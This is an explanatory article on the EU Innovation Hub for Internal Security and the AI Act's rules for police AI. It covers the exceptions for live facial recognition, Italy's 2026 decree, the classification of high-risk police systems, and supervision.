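# The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security and the AI Act's Rules on Police Use of AI

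## What the Hub is and how the AI Act sorts police uses of AI

The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security is a platform through which the EU's agencies for policing, borders, criminal justice and fundamental rights share their work on new technology. Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, hosts it in The Hague. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed duties on a larger number, and does not apply to national security.

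The Hub is connected to the AI Act through its members. Some use the kinds of system that the Act regulates, some build them, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examines how such systems affect people's rights. An early Hub proposal involved several of these roles. In 2021 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, proposed a project on AI in ETIAS, the system for pre-screening visitors who need no visa. EU law already required ETIAS to use an algorithm to compare travellers' data with risk indicators. In *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2021), Europol expected the border agency Frontex to cooperate, because Frontex's ETIAS Central Unit would define those indicators.

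### Origin and mandate

The Hub began as a plan for an innovation "lab" at Europol. The member states' interior ministers expressed "overall support" for the lab in October 2019, according to the Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 October 2019* (2019), and discussed it again over lunch on 2 December. The Finnish Presidency, then chairing the Council, had put a joint lab at Europol first among the themes of its report on internal security, as the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019) shows. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2019) record only that ministers "confirmed" the work streams in that report. *Building the infrastructure*, by Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors EU security policy, treats December as the moment of approval, while Europol and the Council's own officials usually cite October.

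Officials then turned the ministers' single lab into two projects. Europol set up an Innovation Lab, citing the October meeting as its authority. The Council Presidency took a plan for a wider network to COSI, the Council committee of senior national officials that coordinates operational work on internal security. A footnote in the Council of the EU's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2020) renamed the initiative "the Hub" to distinguish it from the labs run by individual agencies. COSI approved the main principles in February 2020 and the governance details that May.

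Under those principles, the Hub is a network of existing labs that aims to get new products to people who work in internal security. COSI first asked it to map current projects, find gaps in what practitioners have, support research, and advise on EU funding. Later, it was to forecast technology and pilot shared tools. The Hub cannot give its members orders, because COSI promised them that it would not interfere with their autonomy. COSI put FRA in the network so that developers would consider fundamental rights throughout the innovation process.

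A Steering Group of agencies, participating member states and the European Commission directs the Hub's work. The Commission's home affairs department and a national official nominated by COSI co-chair the group. COSI continues to supervise the Hub. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Standing Committee on Operational Cooperation* (2026) records that COSI took note of the Hub's work plan and its activity report for the previous year in February 2026.

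None of this gives the Hub a legislative role. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council adopt them. The closest provision in COSI's principles is that the Hub or its participants should supply input to policy making "if so requested". Police bodies associated with the Hub pressed their views during the AI Act negotiations, but they had no vote on it.

### Members, money and clusters

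Lists of the Hub's members differ. This account follows the one for 2025 in the EU Justice and Home Affairs Agencies Network's *Annual Report 2025*, which has nine agencies taking part alongside EU institutions. Besides Europol, Frontex, eu-LISA and FRA, they are:

- Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors
- CEPOL, which trains police
- the EU Agency for Asylum (EUAA)
- the EU Drugs Agency (EUDA)
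- the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE)

Statewatch lists the institutions as the Commission, the Council's General Secretariat and the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator. On a registration page for a Hub event, the European Commission and Europol (2025) also included the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget.

The Hub is smaller than the length of the list suggests. COSI invited the agencies to lend staff, but few did. In November 2020 Europol (2020) told COSI that it had moved three posts to its own Innovation Lab and that the Lab and the Hub together needed eleven. Three months later the Hub still had only a "virtual" team of more than 30 representatives of its members, who met every fortnight on top of their ordinary jobs. Europol warned that further progress would depend on dedicated staff and money. According to Statewatch, the Hub's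 secretariat kept asking for both in the following years, apparently without success. COSI took the modest step of encouraging the agencies to include Hub activities in their financial programmes (Council of the EU, *Report to the European Parliament and national parliaments*, 2025).

So the Hub gets things done mainly through projects that its members run and pay for. Since 2024 it has grouped this work into thematic clusters, each with a lead body. The EU Justice and Home Affairs Agencies Network describes five for 2025:

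| Cluster | Lead | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Europol | Exchanges on compliance with the AI Act; talks on explainable AI |
| Biometrics | eu-LISA | An open-source tool for measuring the quality of face images |
| Encryption | Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | A decryption training platform, built with CEPOL, for police experts from six member states |
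| Drones and counter-drone systems | Frontex | Live trials in Portugal; a 60-day surveillance trial on the Bulgarian-Turkish border |
| Foresight and key enabling technologies | The Commission's home affairs department | Case studies on drug markets, emerging security challenges and disaster resilience |

Older descriptions list a training cluster in place of the drone cluster. The AI and biometrics clusters are the most relevant to the AI Act. FRA belongs to the Hub but leads none of the five clusters, which matters when assessing COSI's promise about fundamental rights.

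### The Hub, the Lab and the Clearing Board

The Europol Innovation Lab is a unit inside Europol. Europol calls the Hub "a distinct entity from the Lab but hosted at the Lab". The Lab serves police forces, whereas the Hub also serves border guards, prosecutors, and migration and customs officials. The two are easy to confuse because the Lab's staff run the Hub's secretariat and organise its meetings.

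The European Clearing Board is a third body, made up of representatives of national police forces. The heads of the national units that link each country's police to Europol agreed to create it in 2020, on a German initiative. Every EU and Schengen country sends one contact person, and the board meets at least twice a year. Its terms of reference, which Statewatch obtained through an access-to-documents request, let it open and close Core Groups and Strategic Groups. In Core Groups, volunteer countries develop a particular tool together. Strategic Groups can formulate a common police position on a subject such as facial recognition. Europol has described the board as a way for national police to steer the Lab directly, but the board's recommendations do not formally bind the Lab.

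Suppose a national police force wants software to sort through seized video. It takes the idea to the Lab through its contact on the Clearing Board. If enough other countries are interested, the board opens a Core Group, one country leads the development, and the Lab provides expertise and coordinates the work. The project goes on to the Hub only if the tool would also be useful outside policing, for instance to border guards.

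The terminology may soon become even more confusing. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, would give Europol a new legal basis and strengthen the agency itself as "a technology and innovation hub". That phrase refers to Europol's own services to member states, not to the EU Innovation Hub it hosts.

### Who and what the AI Act covers

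The AI Act places duties on people and organisations according to their role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. Public authorities and agencies can be either. If a company sells face-matching software to a police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. A force that writes its own software and puts it to use is both. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, also covers providers in third countries who place systems on the EU market. The provider is harder to identify when several countries build a tool together in a Core Group. It depends on whose name the tool carries when it goes into service.

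Article 3 also defines "law enforcement" as activities by law enforcement authorities, or on their behalf, to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. This includes protecting against threats to public security. The words "on their behalf" cover private contractors. Because the definition depends on the activity, much of what a police force does falls outside it. For example, the AI Act regulates software that ranks police academy applicants as a recruitment tool.

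### From banned to out of scope

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. For police uses, it is simpler to merge the lowest two levels and add a category for uses the Act does not cover.

The top category is prohibited practices, which include software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime on the basis of profiling or personality traits alone. The ban does not stop police from using AI to support an analyst's assessment if the analyst already has objective, verifiable facts that link the person to a crime. The list also includes live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, though exceptions make it more of a restricted practice than a forbidden one.

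High-risk systems are lawful, but providers and deployers must meet detailed requirements on matters such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Most of the police systems in this class appear in Annex III of the AI Act, a list of sensitive uses. One example is a program that helps investigators evaluate the reliability of evidence. It is considered high-risk because an error could help convict someone, and the defendant may have no way to see how the program reached its result.

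Everything else the law covers carries light duties or none. A chatbot through which the public can report a crime must tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Police AI includes such everyday tools. When eu-LISA surveyed national authorities in 2021, most of them interior ministries and police, the 20 countries that replied mentioned chatbots and automatic translation as well as biometric recognition and video analysis, according to Statewatch.

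Finally, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them. A police unit's system is exempt if the unit uses it only to hunt foreign spies, but the Act would apply if the unit used it to investigate ordinary burglaries. The line between national security and law enforcement is hard to draw because the definition of law enforcement already covers threats to "public security".

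### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban applies from 2 December 2026. The European Commission counts it as a ninth prohibited practice, while the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts it as two, for a total of ten, so published totals can differ even when both are up to date. The ban does not remove any power that national law gives authorities to generate abuse material for criminal investigations.

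The more important change for police was the postponement of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the amendments by citing delays in the technical standards that show providers how to meet the legal requirements in practice, and in the national arrangements for supervising the law and checking that systems conform to it. They reasoned that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

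In February 2026, less than six months before the old deadline, the Commission was still telling COSI about an "upcoming" consultation on its draft guidelines for high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU. Governments were also partly responsible for the delays. Member states had to set up the national authorities, and their ministers in the Council then helped to grant the extra time. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger digital package to beat the August deadline. They beat it by six days, on 27 July 2026.

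The postponement covers only the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The prohibitions still bind police, and most of the transparency rules, including the one for chatbots, took effect in August 2026 as planned. But a police force that uses software to evaluate evidence has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027. Until then, the main EU limits on how it handles people's data come from the 2016 directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice.

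## Live facial recognition in public places: the ban, its exceptions and the steps to use them

The AI Act bans live facial recognition in Article 5(1)(h), which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces. The article prohibits "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except for three purposes. Article 5(2) to (7) sets out what police must do before and after they use an exception. The exceptions are a compromise between national governments and the European Parliament, which had wanted a total ban.

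The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these provisions with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines show how the Commission is likely to judge a police operation or a national law.

### What the ban covers

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies to a police operation only if the operation meets every part of the definition. If it does not, the system usually still counts as high-risk.

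*Remote biometric identification* means working out who people are without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their face, walk or voice with a reference database. An airport e-gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph falls outside this definition because it only verifies that they are who they claim to be. A metro gate that passengers deliberately approach to pay with their faces also falls outside, because it is not "remote", but surveillance cameras on the station ceiling are remote. A sign about the cameras does not change this, because the Commission expects people to step in front of the camera knowingly for their involvement to count as active.

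*Real time* includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by pausing the software for a minute. The Act does not specify how long a delay can be. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is too long to count as real time at least once the person has probably left the place. Scanning concertgoers as they arrive is therefore live identification, while searching the same footage after the concert because of an incident is retrospective.

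A *publicly accessible space* is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if it is privately owned or visitors need a ticket. Shops, stations and stadiums qualify, but prisons, chat rooms and offices that staff enter with a badge do not. The definition also excludes border checkpoints, which matters to the Hub's border agencies. The street leading to a checkpoint is normally included. An airport can therefore contain both publicly accessible spaces and areas outside the definition.

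Whether a system is used for a *law enforcement purpose* depends on whose task it performs. A shopping centre that looks for shoplifters for itself is outside Article 5(1)(h), but the ban applies if the police have entrusted it with the search. A system outside the ban can still be unlawful under general data protection law, which did not allow a Dutch supermarket to use live facial recognition against shoplifters. The same law governs a search for a vulnerable missing person if the country treats it as an administrative matter and nobody suspects a crime.

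The ban also covers only the use of these systems. In one of the Commission's examples, police install cameras capable of live face matching near places of worship, pharmacies and venues popular with LGBT+ people. Installing the cameras does not breach Article 5, but using them to identify people indiscriminately would, and passers-by cannot tell whether this is happening.

### The three exceptions

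Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable
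- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a criminal penalty, if the offence carries a maximum custodial sentence of at least four years in the country concerned

Annex II lists sixteen categories of crime: terrorism; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; drug trafficking; trafficking in weapons, munitions or explosives; murder and grievous bodily injury; trade in human organs or tissue; smuggling of nuclear or radioactive material; kidnapping, hostage-taking and illegal restraint; crimes that the International Criminal Court can try; hijacking of ships or aircraft; rape; environmental crime; armed or organised robbery; sabotage; and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these.

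Some of these categories, especially drug trafficking, are broad, and a list of offences would not by itself prevent dragnets. The Commission gives the example of a festival where police compare everyone at the entrances with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Although drug trafficking is in Annex II, the Commission considers this unlawful because the police only hope that someone on the list will turn up. It might be lawful if they had a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reasons to believe he would be there.

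Police may use live identification under an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A country may allow one exception and not the others, and if it passes no such law, the ban applies in full.

### An abducted child at a railway station

Suppose someone has abducted a seven-year-old girl. A witness overheard the abductor planning to leave by train that afternoon, and the police have a recent photograph of the girl. The city's main station has cameras that can match faces, and national law permits live searches for abduction victims.

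Under Article 5(2), the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", so they load the girl's photograph and leave out people named in the region's unserved arrest warrants. If they have a picture of the abductor, they may be able to add him under the exception for suspects, because kidnapping is in Annex II, but national law would also have to allow it.

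The Commission reads "confirm the identity" rather broadly in other cases. It accepts that police may search for an attacker whose identity they do not know, provided they have concrete information about a planned attack and a database of the terrorist group's members. A court could read the phrase more narrowly.

The police must then weigh the harm to the girl if the cameras stay off against the consequences for everyone else who walks through the station. The Commission expects them to consider less intrusive methods, which here might mean putting officers on the platforms. The search must also have limits in time, place and persons. On these facts, the police could defend searching one station for one afternoon, but not using every camera in the city for a month.

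Article 5(2) also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. The force describes the system and its intended use, the people affected, the risks to their rights, how humans will check its results, and what happens if something goes wrong. The people affected include passers-by and everyone in the reference database, as well as the person sought. The force writes this assessment in general terms before it first puts the system into service, and covers the girl's case in its request for authorisation. Article 27, which defines the assessment, is one of the postponed high-risk rules, but the Commission expects police who use live identification to follow it in the meantime.

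The force must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency, it may start using the system before registering it, as long as it registers without undue delay. The Act has no such allowance for the impact assessment, so a force that has not prepared one in advance would struggle to use the exception to search for a child on the day they go missing.

Under Article 5(3), a court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise each use in advance. It may do so only if it is satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary, proportionate and no wider than it has to be. The witness's account and the train times would be central to the request. The police need a new authorisation for each search, although Article 5 did not require one to install the cameras.

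In an urgent case, the police may start using live facial recognition without authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay, and within 24 hours at the latest. According to the European Commission, the 24 hours begin when the cameras are on and the system makes its first comparison. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. This includes any database they built for the search, but they may keep one they already held lawfully for other purposes. The Commission suggests that if the police challenge the refusal, a trustee could hold the data until the final decision.

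Suppose the system flags a child on platform 4 who is holding a man's hand. The police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on him, such as arresting and jailing him, based on the match alone. He may be her uncle, or the system may have mistaken her for another child. A separate rule for high-risk systems will generally require two competent people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

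Under Article 5(4), the police must notify the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority of each use, leaving out sensitive operational data. Article 5(5) requires the national law to specify the permitted purposes and offences and to set rules for requesting, issuing, using and supervising authorisations. The government must notify the Commission of the law within 30 days of adopting it. A country may be stricter than the AI Act, but it cannot add purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* predicts that practice will still differ between countries, because each chooses its own exceptions and defines and punishes offences in its own criminal law.

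Under Article 5(6), the two supervisory authorities report each year to the Commission on the use of live identification, including the number and outcome of authorisation decisions. Article 5(7) requires the Commission to publish annual reports based on aggregated data, so the search for the girl would appear as part of a total, without details of the operation.

If the police at the station are instead looking for a man who took a jacket from a shop on the concourse, the ban still applies, because the cameras and software are the same and the search meets every part of the definition. No exception covers it, because the man is not a victim or a missing person, he threatens nobody's life, and shoplifting is not in Annex II. Completing the impact assessment and registration would not make the search lawful, because no judge has the power to authorise it. Raising the maximum sentence for theft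 to five years would not make it lawful either, because an offence must be listed in Annex II as well as carry a long enough sentence. If the man had threatened the cashier with a gun, however, the offence might be armed robbery, which is on the list.

### Matching after the event

The police can still look for the shoplifter in recorded footage, because the AI Act does not ban retrospective identification. The Act treats it as a high-risk use and sets extra conditions for it in Article 26(10) (European Parliament and Council, 2024).

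| | Live matching | Retrospective matching |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Lawful, with high-risk duties |
| Offences, when seeking a suspect | Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | In advance; in urgent cases, police must request it within 24 hours | In advance or within 48 hours; none for the initial identification of a suspect |
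| Date of application | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Police do not need authorisation under Article 26(10) for the initial identification of a suspect. If a shop's camera records the face of a thief whose name nobody knows, they may compare the image with their custody photographs, as long as objective and verifiable facts link him directly to the theft. Once they have a name, they may want to search a week of station recordings for his face to see where he went. That is a targeted search for a suspect, and it needs authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

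One objection is that a delay does little for the person identified. Someone who stays away from a demonstration for fear of being recognised will not be reassured if the police can still identify them the next day. In one of the Commission's examples, police use street cameras and social media photographs to identify a protest organiser who failed to notify the city, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. The AI Act prohibits live matching in this case, but not matching afterwards.

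Defenders of the distinction can reply that retrospective matching is still regulated. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person, and bans adverse decisions based solely on a match. The Commission also doubts that identifying the protest organiser would be "strictly necessary", as EU data protection rules for police require. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found both live and retrospective facial recognition of a peaceful protester disproportionate.

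Another reason to treat live matching more strictly than retrospective matching is that officers may act on a mistake before anyone has time to check it. This is a good argument if the concern is wrongful arrests, but a weaker one if the concern is anonymity in public. Until Article 26(10) applies, the limits on retrospective matching come from data protection law, human rights law and any national rules.

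### Italy's 2026 decree

Italy tested the boundary between live and retrospective matching almost at once. Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) records that the government sent a draft decree on police use of AI to parliament on 24 June 2026. Article 8 of the draft allowed live identification for preventive purposes and for finding missing people and victims, with a public prosecutor's authorisation.

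Article 10 was more controversial. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, it allowed AI-equipped cameras at stadiums, large gatherings and similar venues, and allowed biometric data from people entering to be stored locally for seven days. After a crime or an attempted crime, police could use facial recognition to identify people who were already suspects based on video or photographs. A police official would be responsible for this. Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi denied that the decree created a generalised "Big Brother".

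At the end of July, a Commission spokesperson responded that the AI Act clearly prohibits using AI to monitor people's daily movements in public (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). The spokesperson was stating the general rule at a press briefing and made no legal finding against Article 10. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected more specifically to the mass collection of biometric data in public spaces. The government answered that collection and recognition were separate stages, and that biometric processing would begin only after an offence.

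The wording of Article 5(1)(h) gives the government's argument some support. Storing a face without comparing it with anything does not identify anyone, and a comparison several days later is not in real time. But data protection law still requires police to show that the storage is strictly necessary, which is difficult when nearly everyone in the stadium has done nothing wrong. Article 5 also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV, and it is unclear whether recording every face at a gate amounts to scraping. Italy's data protection authority wanted the decree to state that analysis could begin only after a crime, and considered the description of the venues too broad.

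Ministers approved a revised text on 4 August. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) listed the new safeguards as checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion of images after seven days. Vinciguerra (2026) concluded in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* that the basic scheme had not changed.

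Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* examined Article 8 of the August text. Under the article, senior police commanders apply to the public prosecutor of the district capital, who can authorise live matching for up to fifteen days and extend it once for another fifteen. The authorisation must define the area and the people sought, and police must create a separate database for each purpose. Much of this follows the AI Act closely, but two features could cause problems in court.

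The Commission's guidelines suggest that a prosecutor involved in an investigation may not be independent enough to authorise live identification. They cite a Court of Justice ruling that such a prosecutor is not independent enough to authorise access to data. Authorisation by a judge, or by a prosecutor with no part in the case, would be easier to defend.

The August text also requires police without authorisation to erase the data, "without prejudice to data lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The AI Act contains no such exception. The clause would be harmless if it covered only databases the police already held lawfully, but it would conflict with Article 5(3) if it let them keep faces captured during the unauthorised search. The data protection authority had asked the government in July to define the exceptions in law, but the August text only referred to an existing decree on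 police data.

The law now in force is Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. It appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and has applied since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It permits live identification in specified cases if the judicial authorities authorise it. In *Ecco il decreto 160*, Cavalli (2026) objects that the faces of people entering events are still stored for seven days, a time limit that il Giornale had presented as a safeguard. Cavalli also complains that a prosecutor may become involved only after twelve hours and a judge up to three days later. For live matching, twelve hours would be within the AI Act's 24-hour limit for urgent requests, but if a court decided that only the judge was independent enough, police would have to apply to the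 judge within that limit.

On 1 October, the day after the decree took effect, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported the technology's deployment. The date matches the start of the legal power but does not prove that police had already carried out a live search. The annual reports under Article 5(6) should eventually show how many authorisations Italian police have sought and how many they have received.

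## High-risk police systems, secrecy and the national security exclusion

Much of the AI that police use does not involve live facial recognition. The AI Act regulates these other systems closely mainly when their purpose is listed in Annex III, which sets out high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics (point 1) and law enforcement (point 6). The Act's detailed duties usually do not apply to police software with purposes not listed there.

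The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for this guidance, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May, with consultation open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The examples below come from that draft, so they show the Commission's provisional view.

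### The listed uses

| Use in point 6 | High-risk example | Example outside that use |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Risk that a person becomes a victim of crime | Scoring the danger to a victim of domestic violence | Predicting where road accidents will happen |
| (b) Polygraphs and similar tools | Analysing facial micro-expressions during an interrogation | Transcribing an interview and flagging changes of tone, without judging truthfulness |
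| (c) Reliability of evidence | Checking whether video evidence is a deepfake | Matching the marks on a bullet to a database |
| (d) Risk that a person offends or reoffends, or assessment of personality traits or past criminal behaviour | Scoring detained young suspects for the likelihood of reoffending | Predicting which neighbourhoods burglars will target |
| (e) Profiling during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime | Flagging social media users for possible extremist affiliation | Linking similar crimes into a series without pointing to a particular person |

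A system in the right-hand column can still be high-risk for another reason. The interview software, for instance, might count as emotion recognition. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* summarises the three biometric uses in point 1 as emotion recognition, remote biometric identification, and sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics inferred from their biometric data.

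Article 5 bans some biometric uses but restricts police less than most other users. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so it does not prohibit police from using the technology in an interrogation. The ban on inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Annex III does not authorise any of these uses, so police still need a legal basis in other EU or national law.

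The boundaries of point 6 can look arbitrary. The European Commission treats bullet matching as a database search rather than an evaluation of evidence. This fits the wording of point 6(c), but a false match could help convict an innocent person, as a missed deepfake could. The Commission also leaves out gunshot detectors, video software that detects a fighting stance without identifying anyone, and number plate readers, although it acknowledges that number plate data could later allow police to reconstruct people's travel.

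### When a provider can opt out

Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
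- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

This "filter" is meant to exempt software that does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission would exempt a program that a probation service uses to check risk assessment forms for empty fields and mismatched dates, and one that gathers past convictions and probation reports into a case file. It would not treat labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, because the labels could influence the person reading them. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human approval step or by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately.

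A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. If the probation program also estimated an offender's likelihood of reoffending, the provider could no longer use the filter. The Commission's reason is that profiling endangers due process, data protection and equal treatment. Another reason is that the filter is for software that leaves the judgement to someone else, and a profile is already a judgement about a person.

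Providers apply the filter without prior approval. They must document their assessment, register the system, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. For police systems, the register entry omits the condition the provider relied on, so an authority may not notice a doubtful classification unless it asks for the assessment. The AI Omnibus also removed the provider's summary of its reasons from the entries for other systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified the shorter entries as more proportionate.

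### Three versions of a burglary tool

Suppose a city's police ask a company for software to predict burglaries.

The company first offers a map. Its software scores each street for the coming week using the times and places of past burglaries, and uses no data about residents. The European Commission places such tools outside point 6 because they make no prediction about an identifiable person. Police tend to record more crime where they patrol more, so the map may keep sending them back to the same streets. Article 15 requires providers to address such feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn, but the map is not high-risk.

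The police then ask for names. The company adds residents' ages, jobs, debts and family circumstances, and the software ranks the people most likely to commit a burglary. The police have no evidence linking anyone on the list to a burglary. Article 5(1)(d) bans this version because it predicts crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The company may not sell it for this purpose, and the police may not use it. Having an officer approve each name would not lift the ban, because there would still be no evidence against the people listed.

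Police may use the version that assesses an existing suspect. For example, detectives may have found a man's fingerprints on a broken window and phone records that place him near two other burglaries. The software then helps an officer assess whether he was involved. Article 5(1)(d) allows this because "objective and verifiable facts" already link him to a crime. The Commission considers this condition met where a reasonable suspicion already exists. This version is still high-risk, and the filter cannot exempt it because it profiles the man.

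One of the European Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this distinction. After a child goes missing, software analyses the neighbourhood's registered sex offenders, their movements and the types of children they have abused, and picks out potential suspects. The Commission classifies this as high-risk rather than banned, because past crimes and "other verifiable facts" support the assessment. But a past conviction concerns an earlier crime, and unless something links the person to this disappearance, it is hard to see what the reasonable suspicion is based on.

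The draft is also confusing about criminal records. Point 6(d) lists the assessment of past criminal behaviour as a high-risk use, but one paragraph of the draft excludes systems that rely solely on that assessment. Guidelines cannot narrow the law in this way, so the final version should resolve the conflict.

### The duties and the adjustments for police

From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, test for accuracy, secure the system against tampering and keep technical documentation. They must also design the system to log its operation and allow human oversight. Before the system goes into service, they must assess whether it meets the requirements. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for the uses in point 6, so a police force that writes its own software certifies its own work. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor, which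 is the market surveillance authority if police will use the system.

Deployers must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The AI Omnibus lets them include relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage them to neglect rights other than privacy.

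Several of these duties are lighter for police. Article 14(5) requires two people to check a remote biometric match, but EU or national law can waive this requirement where it is deemed disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, whose authorities are the most likely to use the technology. Even with a waiver, police may not take an adverse decision based solely on a match.

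Article 49(4) puts police, migration and border systems in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and the responsible supervisory authorities can see it. The entries also omit the description of the system's data and operating logic, and the summary of the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment. A resident of the city with the burglary tool could not learn from the database that the tool exists.

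A high-risk system normally cannot go into service until the provider has completed the conformity assessment, but Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a temporary exception. Under Article 46(2), police may start using a system without that authorisation for urgent and exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use "without undue delay", but the 24-hour limit for live facial recognition does not apply. If the authority refuses, police must immediately stop using the system and discard the results and outputs.

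The Act also protects "sensitive operational data", which Article 3 defines as data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Police need not include this data when they report to a provider on a system's performance, and authorities do not exchange it with each other under the Act. If a police force is the provider, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with suitable security clearance may see it. If the authority has enough cleared staff, the secrecy rules therefore restrict what it can share more than what it can inspect.

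### Who supervises whom

Under Article 74(8), the market surveillance authority for police systems must be either the member state's data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. A country therefore cannot leave this supervision to its interior ministry.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, supervises Europol, Frontex and other EU agencies. If Europol provides a tool under its own name and a national force uses it, the EDPS supervises Europol as provider, while the national authority supervises the force as deployer. The EDPS can fine an EU agency up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice, whereas member states decide whether their own public authorities can face fines.

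The AI Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over many systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. That power does not generally extend to police forces that deploy these systems. If a force buys an investigation assistant from the company that built the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company, and the national authority still supervises the force. The EDPS still supervises EU agencies.

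An exception also keeps AI systems under national supervision when police forces are the providers. Its wording is awkward because it covers systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which concerns only financial institutions. The sensible reading is that this condition applies only to financial institutions, since otherwise the exception would not cover police systems.

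Under the AI Omnibus, equality bodies and other rights authorities now request documents created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, the rights authorities keep any powers they have under other laws to ask police directly.

### Systems already in use

Article 111 gives existing systems more time to comply, but the bans in Article 5 still apply to them. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The AI Omnibus delayed the start of this grace period but not its end, shortening it from four years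 to two years and eight months.

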